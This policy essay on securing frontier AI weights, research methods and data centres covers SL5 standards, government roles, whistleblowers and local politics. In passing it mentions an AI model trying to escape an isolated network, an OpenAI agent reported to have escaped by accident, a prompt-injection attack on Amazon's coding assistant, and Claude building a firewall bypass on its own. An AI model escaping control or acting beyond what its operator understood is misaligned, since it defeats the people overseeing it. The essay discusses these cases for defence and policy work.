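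The design centres on a network with no connection to the outside world. It can link several buildings, including ordinary research offices, as long as each building meets the standard. All traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose it.

This network contains smaller areas called weight enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models. Researchers can write and try out code fairly freely in the wider network, but the company has to test the code and sign it cryptographically before it may access the weights. Nobody may write code interactively inside an enclave, and hardware limits how much data can leave with the results.

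Each enclave must fit inside one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Staff must carry any large amount of data between enclaves on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. They offer one speculative workaround, in which the sites exchange their updates by disk once a day, and ask for better ideas.

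The rooms follow some of the US government's rules for places where officials handle its most sensitive intelligence. They have interlocking double doors, no wireless devices and, unless safety codes require them, no windows. Nobody may be inside alone. Because electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that a spy could read, cabinets in the enclaves must weaken those signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

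The Task Force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. This is only possible if they start work now on buildings, staff vetting and chips. Buildings need the right walls, wiring and shielding from the outset. Vetting needs trained investigators, legal advice and time to examine staff. Chips take longest to influence because the designer has to include security features before sending the design to the factory.

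Under the draft, an AI chip should refuse access even to the computer that controls it, encrypt everything it sends to other chips, and prove what software it is running. Current products fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely partly on a separate processor to protect their memory, and makers of commercial chips generally do not claim that their products can withstand physical attack.

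Some of the remaining gaps may need a government to close them. A company can ask employees to fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, but it can check the answers only against sources that private firms may lawfully use. The strongest network encryptors that the National Security Agency certifies are available only to the government and its contractors, and the government's programme of trusted chip suppliers is mostly restricted to them too.

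Other gaps would remain even with official help. Nobody can reliably detect training data poisoned by a skilled attacker, so the draft would have companies quarantine all outside data, screen it and fund better research. It also leaves specific defences against misbehaving AI models to a later version. This is a serious omission after the events at Hugging Face, although an isolated network and a cap on outgoing data would hinder both a human thief and a model trying to escape.

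According to MATS, a research training programme that lists a Task Force engineer among its mentors, the team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies. These trials should show which of the rules people can work under.

### Research methods are harder to lock up

A cap on the rate of outgoing data that makes a two-terabyte file take 23 days to steal would let a one-page description of a training method out in a few thousandths of a second. Staff at many levels also need to know how a model works to do their jobs, so a company can't protect its methods just by securing a few servers.

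Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways in which an attacker could obtain such methods, and many involve no hacking. For instance, an employee might reveal too much in a conference talk or in conversation with a friend at a rival company.

The main recommended defence is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people know all of it. One team might know how the company selects its training data and another how it adjusts the finished model, so a leak from either reveals only part of how the model was made. But compartments also make it harder for researchers to notice connections between each other's work, which is often how they make progress.

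The burden rises steeply with the level of protection. The two lowest levels consist of standard good practice. The third adds formal classification of information, separate networks and a programme to detect insider threats, but work still resembles that at a normal company. The top two may involve shielded offices, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more here than it does for model weights, because the rules have to cover people's conversations as well as their computers.

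How much protection a method deserves depends partly on how quickly it loses its value. If competitors are likely to discover it within weeks, strict secrecy achieves little. But the combined value of many methods is large. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months because of better methods. At that rate, a thief who obtained a year's improvements would need only about a third as much computing power for the same result.

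### What protection costs, and whether firms can bear it

Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the price of their standard, and the one large sum in it, $1 billion, is the attacker's budget. The burdens that they and RAND describe are mostly years of preparation and slower research. A researcher who changed a line of code would have to submit the change and wait for tests and a signature before rerunning it. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Their estimates of both costs and benefits varied widely, so any precise figure for SL5 deserves some suspicion.

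Isolation also creates a commercial problem. The isolated network can't contain anything the public can reach, so a company could not sell access to a model from inside it. RAND wrote in 2024 that serving customers at SL5 would need further research. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best models would be worth more used internally than sold to customers. That may be right, but a company that depends on sales today cannot plan on it.

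Companies have good reason to fear falling behind. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that without a change of course AI companies will probably automate their research before they reach SL5. The Institute hosts the project and has an interest in sounding urgent, but the dates support its prediction. The draft standard has a target of 2028 or 2029, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028.

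Strict security can help a country keep its lead over a foreign rival and still put the company that adopts it at a disadvantage. As a rough illustration, suppose that security measures slow a company's research by 10 per cent, or about five weeks a year, and that a theft would give a rival a full year of progress. Against that rival, the company comes out ahead if the measures reduce the yearly chance of theft by more than ten percentage points. Against a competitor that neither steals nor slows down, it loses about five weeks a year. A rule that bound all the country's leading companies would remove most of this disadvantage.

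Competition is a much weaker excuse at the lower security levels. Any careful technology company already does most of what SL2 requires. SL3 costs more, but it protects against criminals and dishonest employees, whom a company worth billions of dollars should expect to face whatever its rivals do.

For the highest security levels, the best answer so far is to prepare early and bring the strict rules into force late. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme of this kind, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Suitable buildings and chips cost money in advance, but they don't slow research until the strict rules begin, so a company can pay for most of the preparation without falling behind.

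Under the draft standard, each company decides when the rules begin to apply, because it sets its own threshold for which models need SL5 protection. A company in a close race with competitors would have an obvious reason to decide that its newest model does not need SL5 yet. The company's own security chief or site security manager certifies that its buildings comply, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such a certificate provides meaningful assurance.

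## What governments must do, and who checks them

A government could check a company's own claim to meet the SL5 standard, and it has legal powers that no company has. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that protecting America's leading AI companies is a matter of national security, and that the government should not leave it to the companies' commercial judgement. That is right for tasks that need state powers, but the companies should still be responsible for ordinary work such as closing old accounts.

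### Tasks that need state powers

Warnings based on secret intelligence are the government help that companies would find hardest to replace. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, that directs defence, energy and intelligence chiefs to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. This work could include shared information, joint tests and technical support. An instruction to cooperate is weaker than a duty to warn a company by a set deadline.

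Nevo proposes a dedicated intelligence programme on threats to AI, with regular and emergency reports, and faster security clearances for key company staff. The clearances matter because a company can't act on a secret warning that none of its staff may lawfully read.

Companies also have to share information with the government. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the American think tank IAPS, notes that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government. A company is badly placed to judge this, since the only evidence of such a link may be in an intelligence agency's files. IAPS wants companies to report incidents and near misses, and governments to share declassified intelligence in return.

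Nevo proposes that two US agencies design a screening process for people with access to sensitive systems: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect essential services, and the agency that handles security clearances for the Defense Department. The process might need exceptions to employment law, which have a precedent in nuclear regulation. It would also need an appeal procedure, because many researchers at American AI companies were born abroad and a secret file could end someone's career.

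Nevo also wants the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter. They would use undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins, deception and the logins of supposed insiders, and companies would have to repair critical weaknesses quickly. NSPM-11 leaves room for joint tests, but this programme is only a proposal. Such exercises would be much better evidence than a questionnaire that a system meets SL4 or SL5. The agencies would also learn how to get into the companies, so the terms should require them to reveal every flaw they used and give up their access afterwards.

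Companies have little commercial reason to do some research because every competitor would benefit from it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, already has a programme to translate old software into a safer programming language. IAPS proposes that DARPA hire two more programme managers, one for the security of AI hardware and one for its physical supply chain. Nevo's largest proposal is a government-owned SL5 data centre, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. A feasibility study and small pilot sites would come first. The pilots would run finished models, and could house a model whose dangers became clear only after training. The two managers are cheap enough to hire now, but the full data centre should wait for the pilots' results.

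To deter attackers, a state has to identify and punish them. In June 2026, President Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The threat of prosecution may deter criminals within reach of American courts, but not foreign intelligence officers who stay at home. A state can respond to those officers' governments with sanctions or retaliation. SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* adds that deterrence does not work on AI agents, and urges organisations to plan for recovery as well as prevention. A state can still threaten whoever sends an agent to attack, but nobody chooses the attack when an agent escapes by accident, as OpenAI's did.

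### The 2026 attacks on data centres

Military attack is the clearest case of a threat beyond a company's means. Mint and the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker, writing in Scientific American, described three attacks in 2026:

| Attack | Losses | Backups elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| March: Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. | Equipment and power, and the data that customers kept only at two of the sites. Fire-suppression systems added water damage. | Most customers resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. |
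| 23 September: a Russian attack destroyed a data centre in Kyiv belonging to MiroHost, a web host. | The building, and disruption for about one customer in twenty. | MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. |
| October: Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex. | Disruption to email, payments and navigation, and damage to AI computing equipment. | Russian rules on keeping data inside the country can limit backups abroad. |

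Air defence was the state's job in all three cases. As Stokel-Walker reports, aviation law usually forbids companies from jamming or shooting down drones without official permission. Jamming may not work either, since some new drones don't use radio control signals. In the Gulf, the duty fell first to the Emirati and Bahraini governments, which control their own airspace. Amazon's home government could help only with their consent, so a foreign company should settle the terms of protection before it builds.

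Operators still have work to do, and can put screens around generators and ventilation units, hang nets, and install radar and cameras to spot approaching drones. But most industry standards deal with intruders on the ground. MiroHost's president, Oleksandr Olshansky, also pointed out that no fire-suppression system is designed for a direct hit.

Cloud providers and their customers share responsibility for redundancy, meaning spare copies and machines. The provider has to offer storage in several regions, and the customer has to choose it and pay for it. Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox told Stokel-Walker that many customers don't, because of the cost and complexity. MiroHost made the choice for its customers, which meant roughly doubling its computing capacity.

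The distance between copies matters as much as their number. Suppose that a region has a 5 per cent chance of war each year, and that each data centre there then has a 50 per cent chance of destruction, independently of the others. A customer with one copy has a 2.5 per cent chance of losing it. A second copy in the same region cuts the chance of losing both only to 1.25 per cent, because one war threatens both. If the second copy is in another region with the same risks but no shared wars, the chance falls to about 0.06 per cent, twenty times lower. (The figures are invented.)

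Recovery in the Gulf depended on where customers had chosen to keep copies of their data. A government that forbids them from using a safer location shares the blame for a resulting loss. A state that requires data to stay within its borders should provide protected storage at home or allow an encrypted copy abroad. Ukrainian providers have kept backups in the European Union.

Backups can preserve an AI company's model weights if a data centre is destroyed, but not its ability to train models, because the chips would be lost. The Yandex sites housed three supercomputers with Nvidia processors that Russia would struggle to replace. Protecting a large training site therefore depends heavily on where the company builds it. IAPS expects energy shortages and permit delays to push many AI data centres outside the West, where they will be especially vulnerable.

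### What designation as critical infrastructure changes

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. In *The Invisible Backbone*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks the president to designate AI as a separate critical infrastructure sector. The sector would include model developers, AI data centres, chip designers, chip factories and the systems that deliver AI services.

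Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would mainly change how the government organises its help. A single lead agency would coordinate with the industry and identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage. Intelligence agencies would estimate the threats to the sector and share what they legally can, and a 2022 law would require companies to report serious incidents. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) also emphasises access to federal services, tools and resources. Designation would not place air defences beside a data centre or oblige a company to reach any of RAND's security levels. Americans for Responsible Innovation looks to Congress for enforceable standards.

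The UK and the EU have focused on facilities. In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure and promised them a dedicated team of officials and priority access to the security agencies. The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 lists cloud and data-centre providers among the organisations that have cybersecurity duties, though its preamble excludes data centres that a company runs only for its own use. Neither creates a sector for AI. The American proposal is wider because it also covers developers, so it would apply to a theft from a researcher's account as well as a fire in a rented building.

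The best argument for a separate sector is that many other industries rely on a few AI products. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a July 2025 attack in which someone inserted malicious instructions into Amazon's coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. A lead agency could have warned hospitals, banks and utilities at the same time.

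The history of the US scheme weakens the argument for a separate AI sector. In 2024 the government declined to create a sector for space systems because, officials said, space was already part of so many others. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI faces distinct threats, such as the theft of model weights, and lacks a regulator able to handle its risks. The group is right about the threats. But it also shows that government, finance, energy and software already use AI, which is very close to the reason officials gave for rejecting a space sector.

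Choosing the lead agency would be awkward too. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy, while Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers CISA.

CISA may be too weak for the job. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that the agency has lost roughly a third of its staff under Trump and reduced its help to operators of critical infrastructure. Acting director Nick Andersen says in MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans' Way of Life at Risk* that the government cannot protect every system equally. By September at least 250 recruits had tentative job offers, and the agency planned to hire about 600 people within a year.

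Even so, designation is worthwhile if Congress pays for the staff to carry it out. Without that staff, AI companies would compete with water systems and power grids for the attention of an agency that already has to ration it.

### Executive Order 14409 and the export ban

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its review of AI models measures how well a model can attack computers, not how well its developer protects it. The two are connected, since a model that is very good at attacking computers is also more dangerous if stolen.

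Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director uses a classified test to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. Participation is voluntary, and this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce its terms against the government in court.

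Officials had 60 days to work out the details. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that they met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. British officials would want an answer to the second question, because they test American models too.

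A few details have leaked. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three sources, that the framework covers only closed models and restricts company employees' use of a new model during the review. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that developers of open models were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition of left and right wants the framework published. Secrecy favours the large companies because they can plan around rules that newcomers have not seen.

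The government soon used compulsion as well. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable and Mythos, two Anthropic models with strong hacking abilities. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable, but the public lost access altogether, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts the shutdown at nineteen days and notes that customers had no warning. Any hospital or bank that relied on the models would have faced a sudden outage caused by the government's decision.

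Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress concludes that the voluntary scheme is really a licensing system. That inference is fair, because a company that has just watched officials switch off a competitor's models will find their requests hard to refuse. But it is an inference about motives, and it comes from a think tank opposed to the administration. Conner, who wrote the analysis, also wrote the October article, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

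Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum have similar worries. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warns that officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies they dislike. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company had sued. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) raises the commercial objection that limits on release and export could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

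The review also creates a security problem. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would attract attackers. IAPS notes that foreign actors often breach even high-security government systems. A government that handles these models should therefore protect them to the standard it expects of their developers.

### A small office for testing models

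The civilian office that tests AI models for the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it receives $10 million a year, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said anonymously that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

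Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has about £66 million a year, as Mint's *AI oversight* reports, or roughly eight times as much. A small budget makes an office depend on others. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a new 600-question chemistry test that a private company, Scale AI, developed with the centre and then published itself. Such partnerships can produce good tests, but the government still needs its own experts to judge their quality.

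Some people told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It might, but an office that needs the White House's favour will find it harder to publish results the White House dislikes.

### How much secrecy is necessary

The case for secrecy covers both the review's findings and the tests. Semafor's technology columnist argues that the review's real purpose is to give the US government a head start in understanding what new models can do. This could help it in both cyberattack and defence, so it would want to keep the findings private anyway. He also thinks critics expect too much, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. Scale AI's head of policy told FedScoop that models learn the answers to widely distributed tests, which then stop measuring ability.

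These are good reasons to hide test questions and newly discovered flaws, but not to hide which kinds of ability trigger a review, how long reviews take or how they end. De Mooy points out that the American government has for decades published the thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A similar threshold for AI would let a developer predict whether its model needed a review.

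Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes using outside assessors from government-funded research centres and publishing criteria for trusted partners. The centres have secure buildings and no financial interest in the developers. But they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

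### Legislators, inspectors, courts and published summaries

Congress has the widest powers. It can question officials, withhold money and write the review into law, with limits on what a president may do. Several senators have asked the administration about the framework, and the Center for American Progress wants Congress to hold hearings and have the power to override a restriction. Whether Congress acts depends on who controls it, since legislators from the president's party may not want to embarrass him. An investigation is also usually far too slow to help a company whose model is offline for nineteen days.

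Inspectors general are watchdogs inside government agencies. They can read classified files that most legislators never see, which makes them the best people to find out whether the NSA applied the same test to two competing companies. De Mooy suggests that any agency failing to report on its reviews should have to notify an inspector general or Congress. But inspectors can only recommend changes, and the president can remove them, as Trump did with at least seventeen in January 2025.

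Courts can give a company a binding remedy, and Anthropic's suit over the supply-chain label shows that companies are willing to sue. Export controls are harder to challenge because the main US statute, from 2018, exempts decisions under it from the usual judicial review of agencies, which leaves mostly constitutional claims. Informal requests are harder still to challenge. OpenAI had no formal order to contest over GPT-5.6, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill has little reason to sue. Congress could fix part of this by requiring written reasons for every restriction and a quick appeal to someone outside the agency that imposed it. De Mooy would also let a company release its model when the review period expires, unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it.

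Published summaries are the easiest remedy, and they make the others work better, because legislators and judges can't question a decision they have never heard of. De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, and for prompt notice of any restriction and its legal basis. Officials could still choose flattering figures, so an inspector general should check them against the classified files.

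Governments could report on their security work in the same way. Each year they could publish how many warnings they sent to AI companies, how long a typical warning took to arrive, how many staff they vetted and how many test attacks they carried out. Because there are only a handful of leading companies, even these totals might reveal sensitive information, so officials might have to combine them or publish them a year late. The figures would still show whether the agencies had done the work.

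## What citizens can be asked to do, and what they are owed

The public pays for much of the government's security work and would suffer if it failed, but few people can do much to prevent a failure. A fair rule would hold people responsible only for what they can control and what they know or could reasonably have found out. Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we do not blame people for what they do under compulsion or in ignorance, unless their ignorance is their own fault.

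Under the same rule, a company or government that hides a danger remains responsible for it, and nobody can fairly blame the public for failing to avoid it.

| Role | What the person controls | What the person can know | A fair request |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Their own account and devices | Mostly what the company tells them | Protect the login |
| Employee | Their own work and access | Often a lot about one part of the company | Follow the security rules and report serious lapses |
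| Independent security researcher | How they test and whom they tell | The flaws they find | Test carefully and report privately |
| Neighbour of a data centre | Very little at the site | What they see, and what officials publish | Call for help in an emergency |
| Voter and taxpayer | One vote | Published facts | Judge the officials who set the rules |

### Users and their accounts

A unique password and a second proof of identity, such as a physical key, can keep a thief from reading a user's conversations or running up bills in the user's name. They can also keep attackers from stealing accounts to send the bulk questions used in distillation. But even the most careful user cannot stop a thief from copying a model's weights out of a data centre.

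OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) divides the work similarly. The company offers to help users spot scams and secure their accounts, and treats protecting model weights and managing insider risk as its own job. Users already send ChatGPT more than 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam.

Small chores add up when a company has many users. OpenAI reports more than 900 million weekly users. If each spent five minutes a year on a security setting, that would take 75 million hours, or about 36,000 years of full-time work. Where OpenAI's engineers can make the safe setting the default, they need to do it only once.

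The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 used similar reasoning when it aimed to move the burden of cybersecurity from individuals, small businesses and local governments to the organisations best able to reduce the risk for everyone. President Trump's strategy of March 2026 puts more emphasis on striking back at attackers and on lighter regulation. This change has not given users more control, so the 2023 reasoning still holds.

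### Employees who report a danger

An employee who notices that a former engineer's account is still open should tell a manager. If the manager does nothing, the employee may have to choose between staying silent and risking their job.

In the United States, the law often gives such an employee little protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal law protects private-sector workers mainly when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that most states protect only reports of illegal acts. A company can guard a dangerous model badly without breaking any law. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, not because a law required it to.

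California went further in 2025 with SB 53, a law on advanced AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects all employees of the companies it covers when they report violations of the law itself. Employees who report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law are protected only if their work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. The danger must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), includes dangers from storing a model, so it could cover badly guarded weights.

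Employees can make a protected report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate, according to the text of the law on FindLaw. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that companies must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on any investigation. But legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The protections would therefore not cover a contractor who reported an open door noticed while repairing servers, even if no employee had seen it.

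A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill several of these gaps. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover contractors and former employees and explicitly protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. A worker would need only a reasonable belief that such a lapse existed. AIWI, which campaigns for the bill, says companies could no longer use arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep such disputes out of court. The bill was still pending in November 2026.

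Reports about security often contain trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover reports of lapses that are dangerous but lawful. The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 is similarly limited to reports of breaches of EU law, although it does cover contractors and suppliers' staff.

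Reporting a concern is harder when it involves classified information. An employee with a security clearance may commit a crime by giving such information to someone without one, even a state attorney general. The employee has to use approved channels, such as an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress. More AI staff will face this restriction if companies receive more classified warnings.

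A recent dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell a warning from a leak. In early October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, also gives the researchers' side. One says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Another says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right.

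A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, because dishonest insiders are a real threat. But California's list of people to whom employees can report with legal protection doesn't include private safety testers, so an employee who warns one depends on the company's permission. New York's attorney general now invites AI workers to use a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. A portal helps only if the officials who read the reports can understand them, so it needs technical staff, some with security clearances.

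### Researchers who find flaws

An independent researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it to the company privately, allows time for a fix (often about 90 days), and then publishes the details. Some companies pay rewards, called bug bounties, for such reports.

A security roundup on Mondaq, citing Wired, describes one such case. Ian Carroll, a researcher whom Anthropic had approved for security work, used Claude to find a flaw in the systems of Front Gate Tickets, which sells tickets for most major US music festivals. He could have issued himself free tickets or exposed customers' records, but he reported the flaw. Front Gate said it fixed the problem within 24 hours.

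The law does not always clearly distinguish Carroll from a burglar. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing the researcher's account, and a later administration can withdraw it.

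In their summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Bold Emerging Technologies and Artificial Intelligence Policy for 2025 and Beyond*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue that AI companies deter independent researchers from exposing flaws. They therefore propose a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for good-faith research, and want bug bounties to cover safety research as well. A more modest bill in Congress, House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would create a voluntary national programme for reporting AI flaws. Its summary mentions a database and common standards, but no legal protection for researchers.

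Lawmakers can attach conditions to a safe harbour for researchers, and a court can check whether they were met. This would answer the objection that every intruder caught inside a system would claim to be a researcher. For example, a researcher who finds a flaw that exposes a model's weights should prove it exists without copying the weights, and should report it promptly.

AI tools make such conditions harder to meet. Carroll said Claude built the technique for getting past the firewall largely on its own, faster than he could understand it. Under the rule of control and knowledge, he could not fully answer for each step. But a researcher who chooses to use such a tool on someone else's computers should answer for that choice. A safe harbour could require researchers to use AI agents only within limits the company has agreed to.

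### Neighbours and the local police

A data centre's owner may be one of the richest companies in the world, while the local police may have only a handful of officers on duty. Mike Chapman, sheriff of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has many data centres, wants operators and emergency services to practise together, according to Police1. They should find out whether a dispatcher can reach the right person at 2 a.m., and rehearse an incident in which the police need to preserve evidence while the operator needs to restore service. They should assign each gap they find to a named person, with a deadline for fixing it.

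This preparation should start before the site opens, and the operator should pay for whatever the police need only because of the data centre. Police also have to distinguish threats from lawful protest. The Police1 commentary warns police not to treat residents as a security threat for opposing a sensitive site.

Since 1986, a US law on emergency planning has let residents ask what hazardous chemicals a local facility stores. For a data centre, these are often diesel and battery acid. Knowing this helps residents prepare for a fire, but not judge whether a foreign government might attack the site. Officials could tell residents what warning to expect and where to go in an emergency without revealing guards' schedules or the building's layout.

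### The lawsuit over xAI's turbines

Neighbours can sometimes go to court when officials will not act. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power its Colossus 2 data centre in nearby Memphis. The NAACP says the company runs them without the permits required by the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. Mississippi's environmental agency had told xAI it did not need permits, because the turbines were temporary and sat on trailers. The complaint cited at least 27 turbines, and by October there were 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

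In June the Justice Department joined the case and asked the judge to dismiss it. A Pentagon official said that Grok, xAI's model, had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* (2026) reports that Mississippi's governor also wrote in support of the company, citing about $20 billion of investment in the state.

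On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. She ruled that the government may join a citizen's lawsuit but not end it. Officials can block such a suit only by bringing and diligently pursuing their own, which they had not done. Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that she found national security irrelevant to the request for dismissal. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* is less precise and gives the impression that she found it irrelevant to the whole case.

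Four days later, the government filed a claim against the NAACP. It argued that only the executive may enforce federal law, and that this power includes deciding not to enforce it. On 30 October, Brown rejected xAI's own challenge to citizen lawsuits. According to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), she reasoned that citizens who sue in their own name over harm to themselves do not exercise the government's power. As of early November, she had not ruled on the NAACP's request to halt the turbines while the case continues.

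The government is right that a neighbourhood group cannot assess how much a shutdown would harm the military, but a judge can hear evidence of that harm when deciding what xAI must do. The Supreme Court weighed such evidence in 2008, when it lifted limits on naval sonar training that environmental groups had won to protect whales. If the government could end the case at the start, xAI would never have to prove that it needs these turbines or explain why it could not get permits first. If the military depends on Grok as heavily as the Pentagon claims, xAI took a risk by powering it with turbines that a court might shut down.

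The case concerns pollution, and federal law gives residents no similar right to sue a company for guarding its model weights badly. Such a right would be hard to use, since residents rarely have evidence about a company's security.

### What voters decided in November 2026

Voters backed restrictions on data centres in 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on the subject in November 2026. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that the measures were held in ten states, including 21 in Ohio, and ranged from bans to advisory votes. The average margin was 49 percentage points, according to Trish (2026), in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people, where local leaders argued that restrictions would reduce revenue.

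In NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). According to some reports, the question also covered AI, which makes the answers harder to interpret. Seventy-six per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found large majorities against one.

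These votes mostly concern power, water and cost, not security. In August researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centres, and opponents explained their reasons in their own words. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Another 13 per cent distrusted AI or the industry, which was the main reason closest to security. A politician who cites the results as support for stricter protection of model weights is reading too much into them.

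The elections may still affect security indirectly. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects the party plans to investigate.

### How much the public should decide

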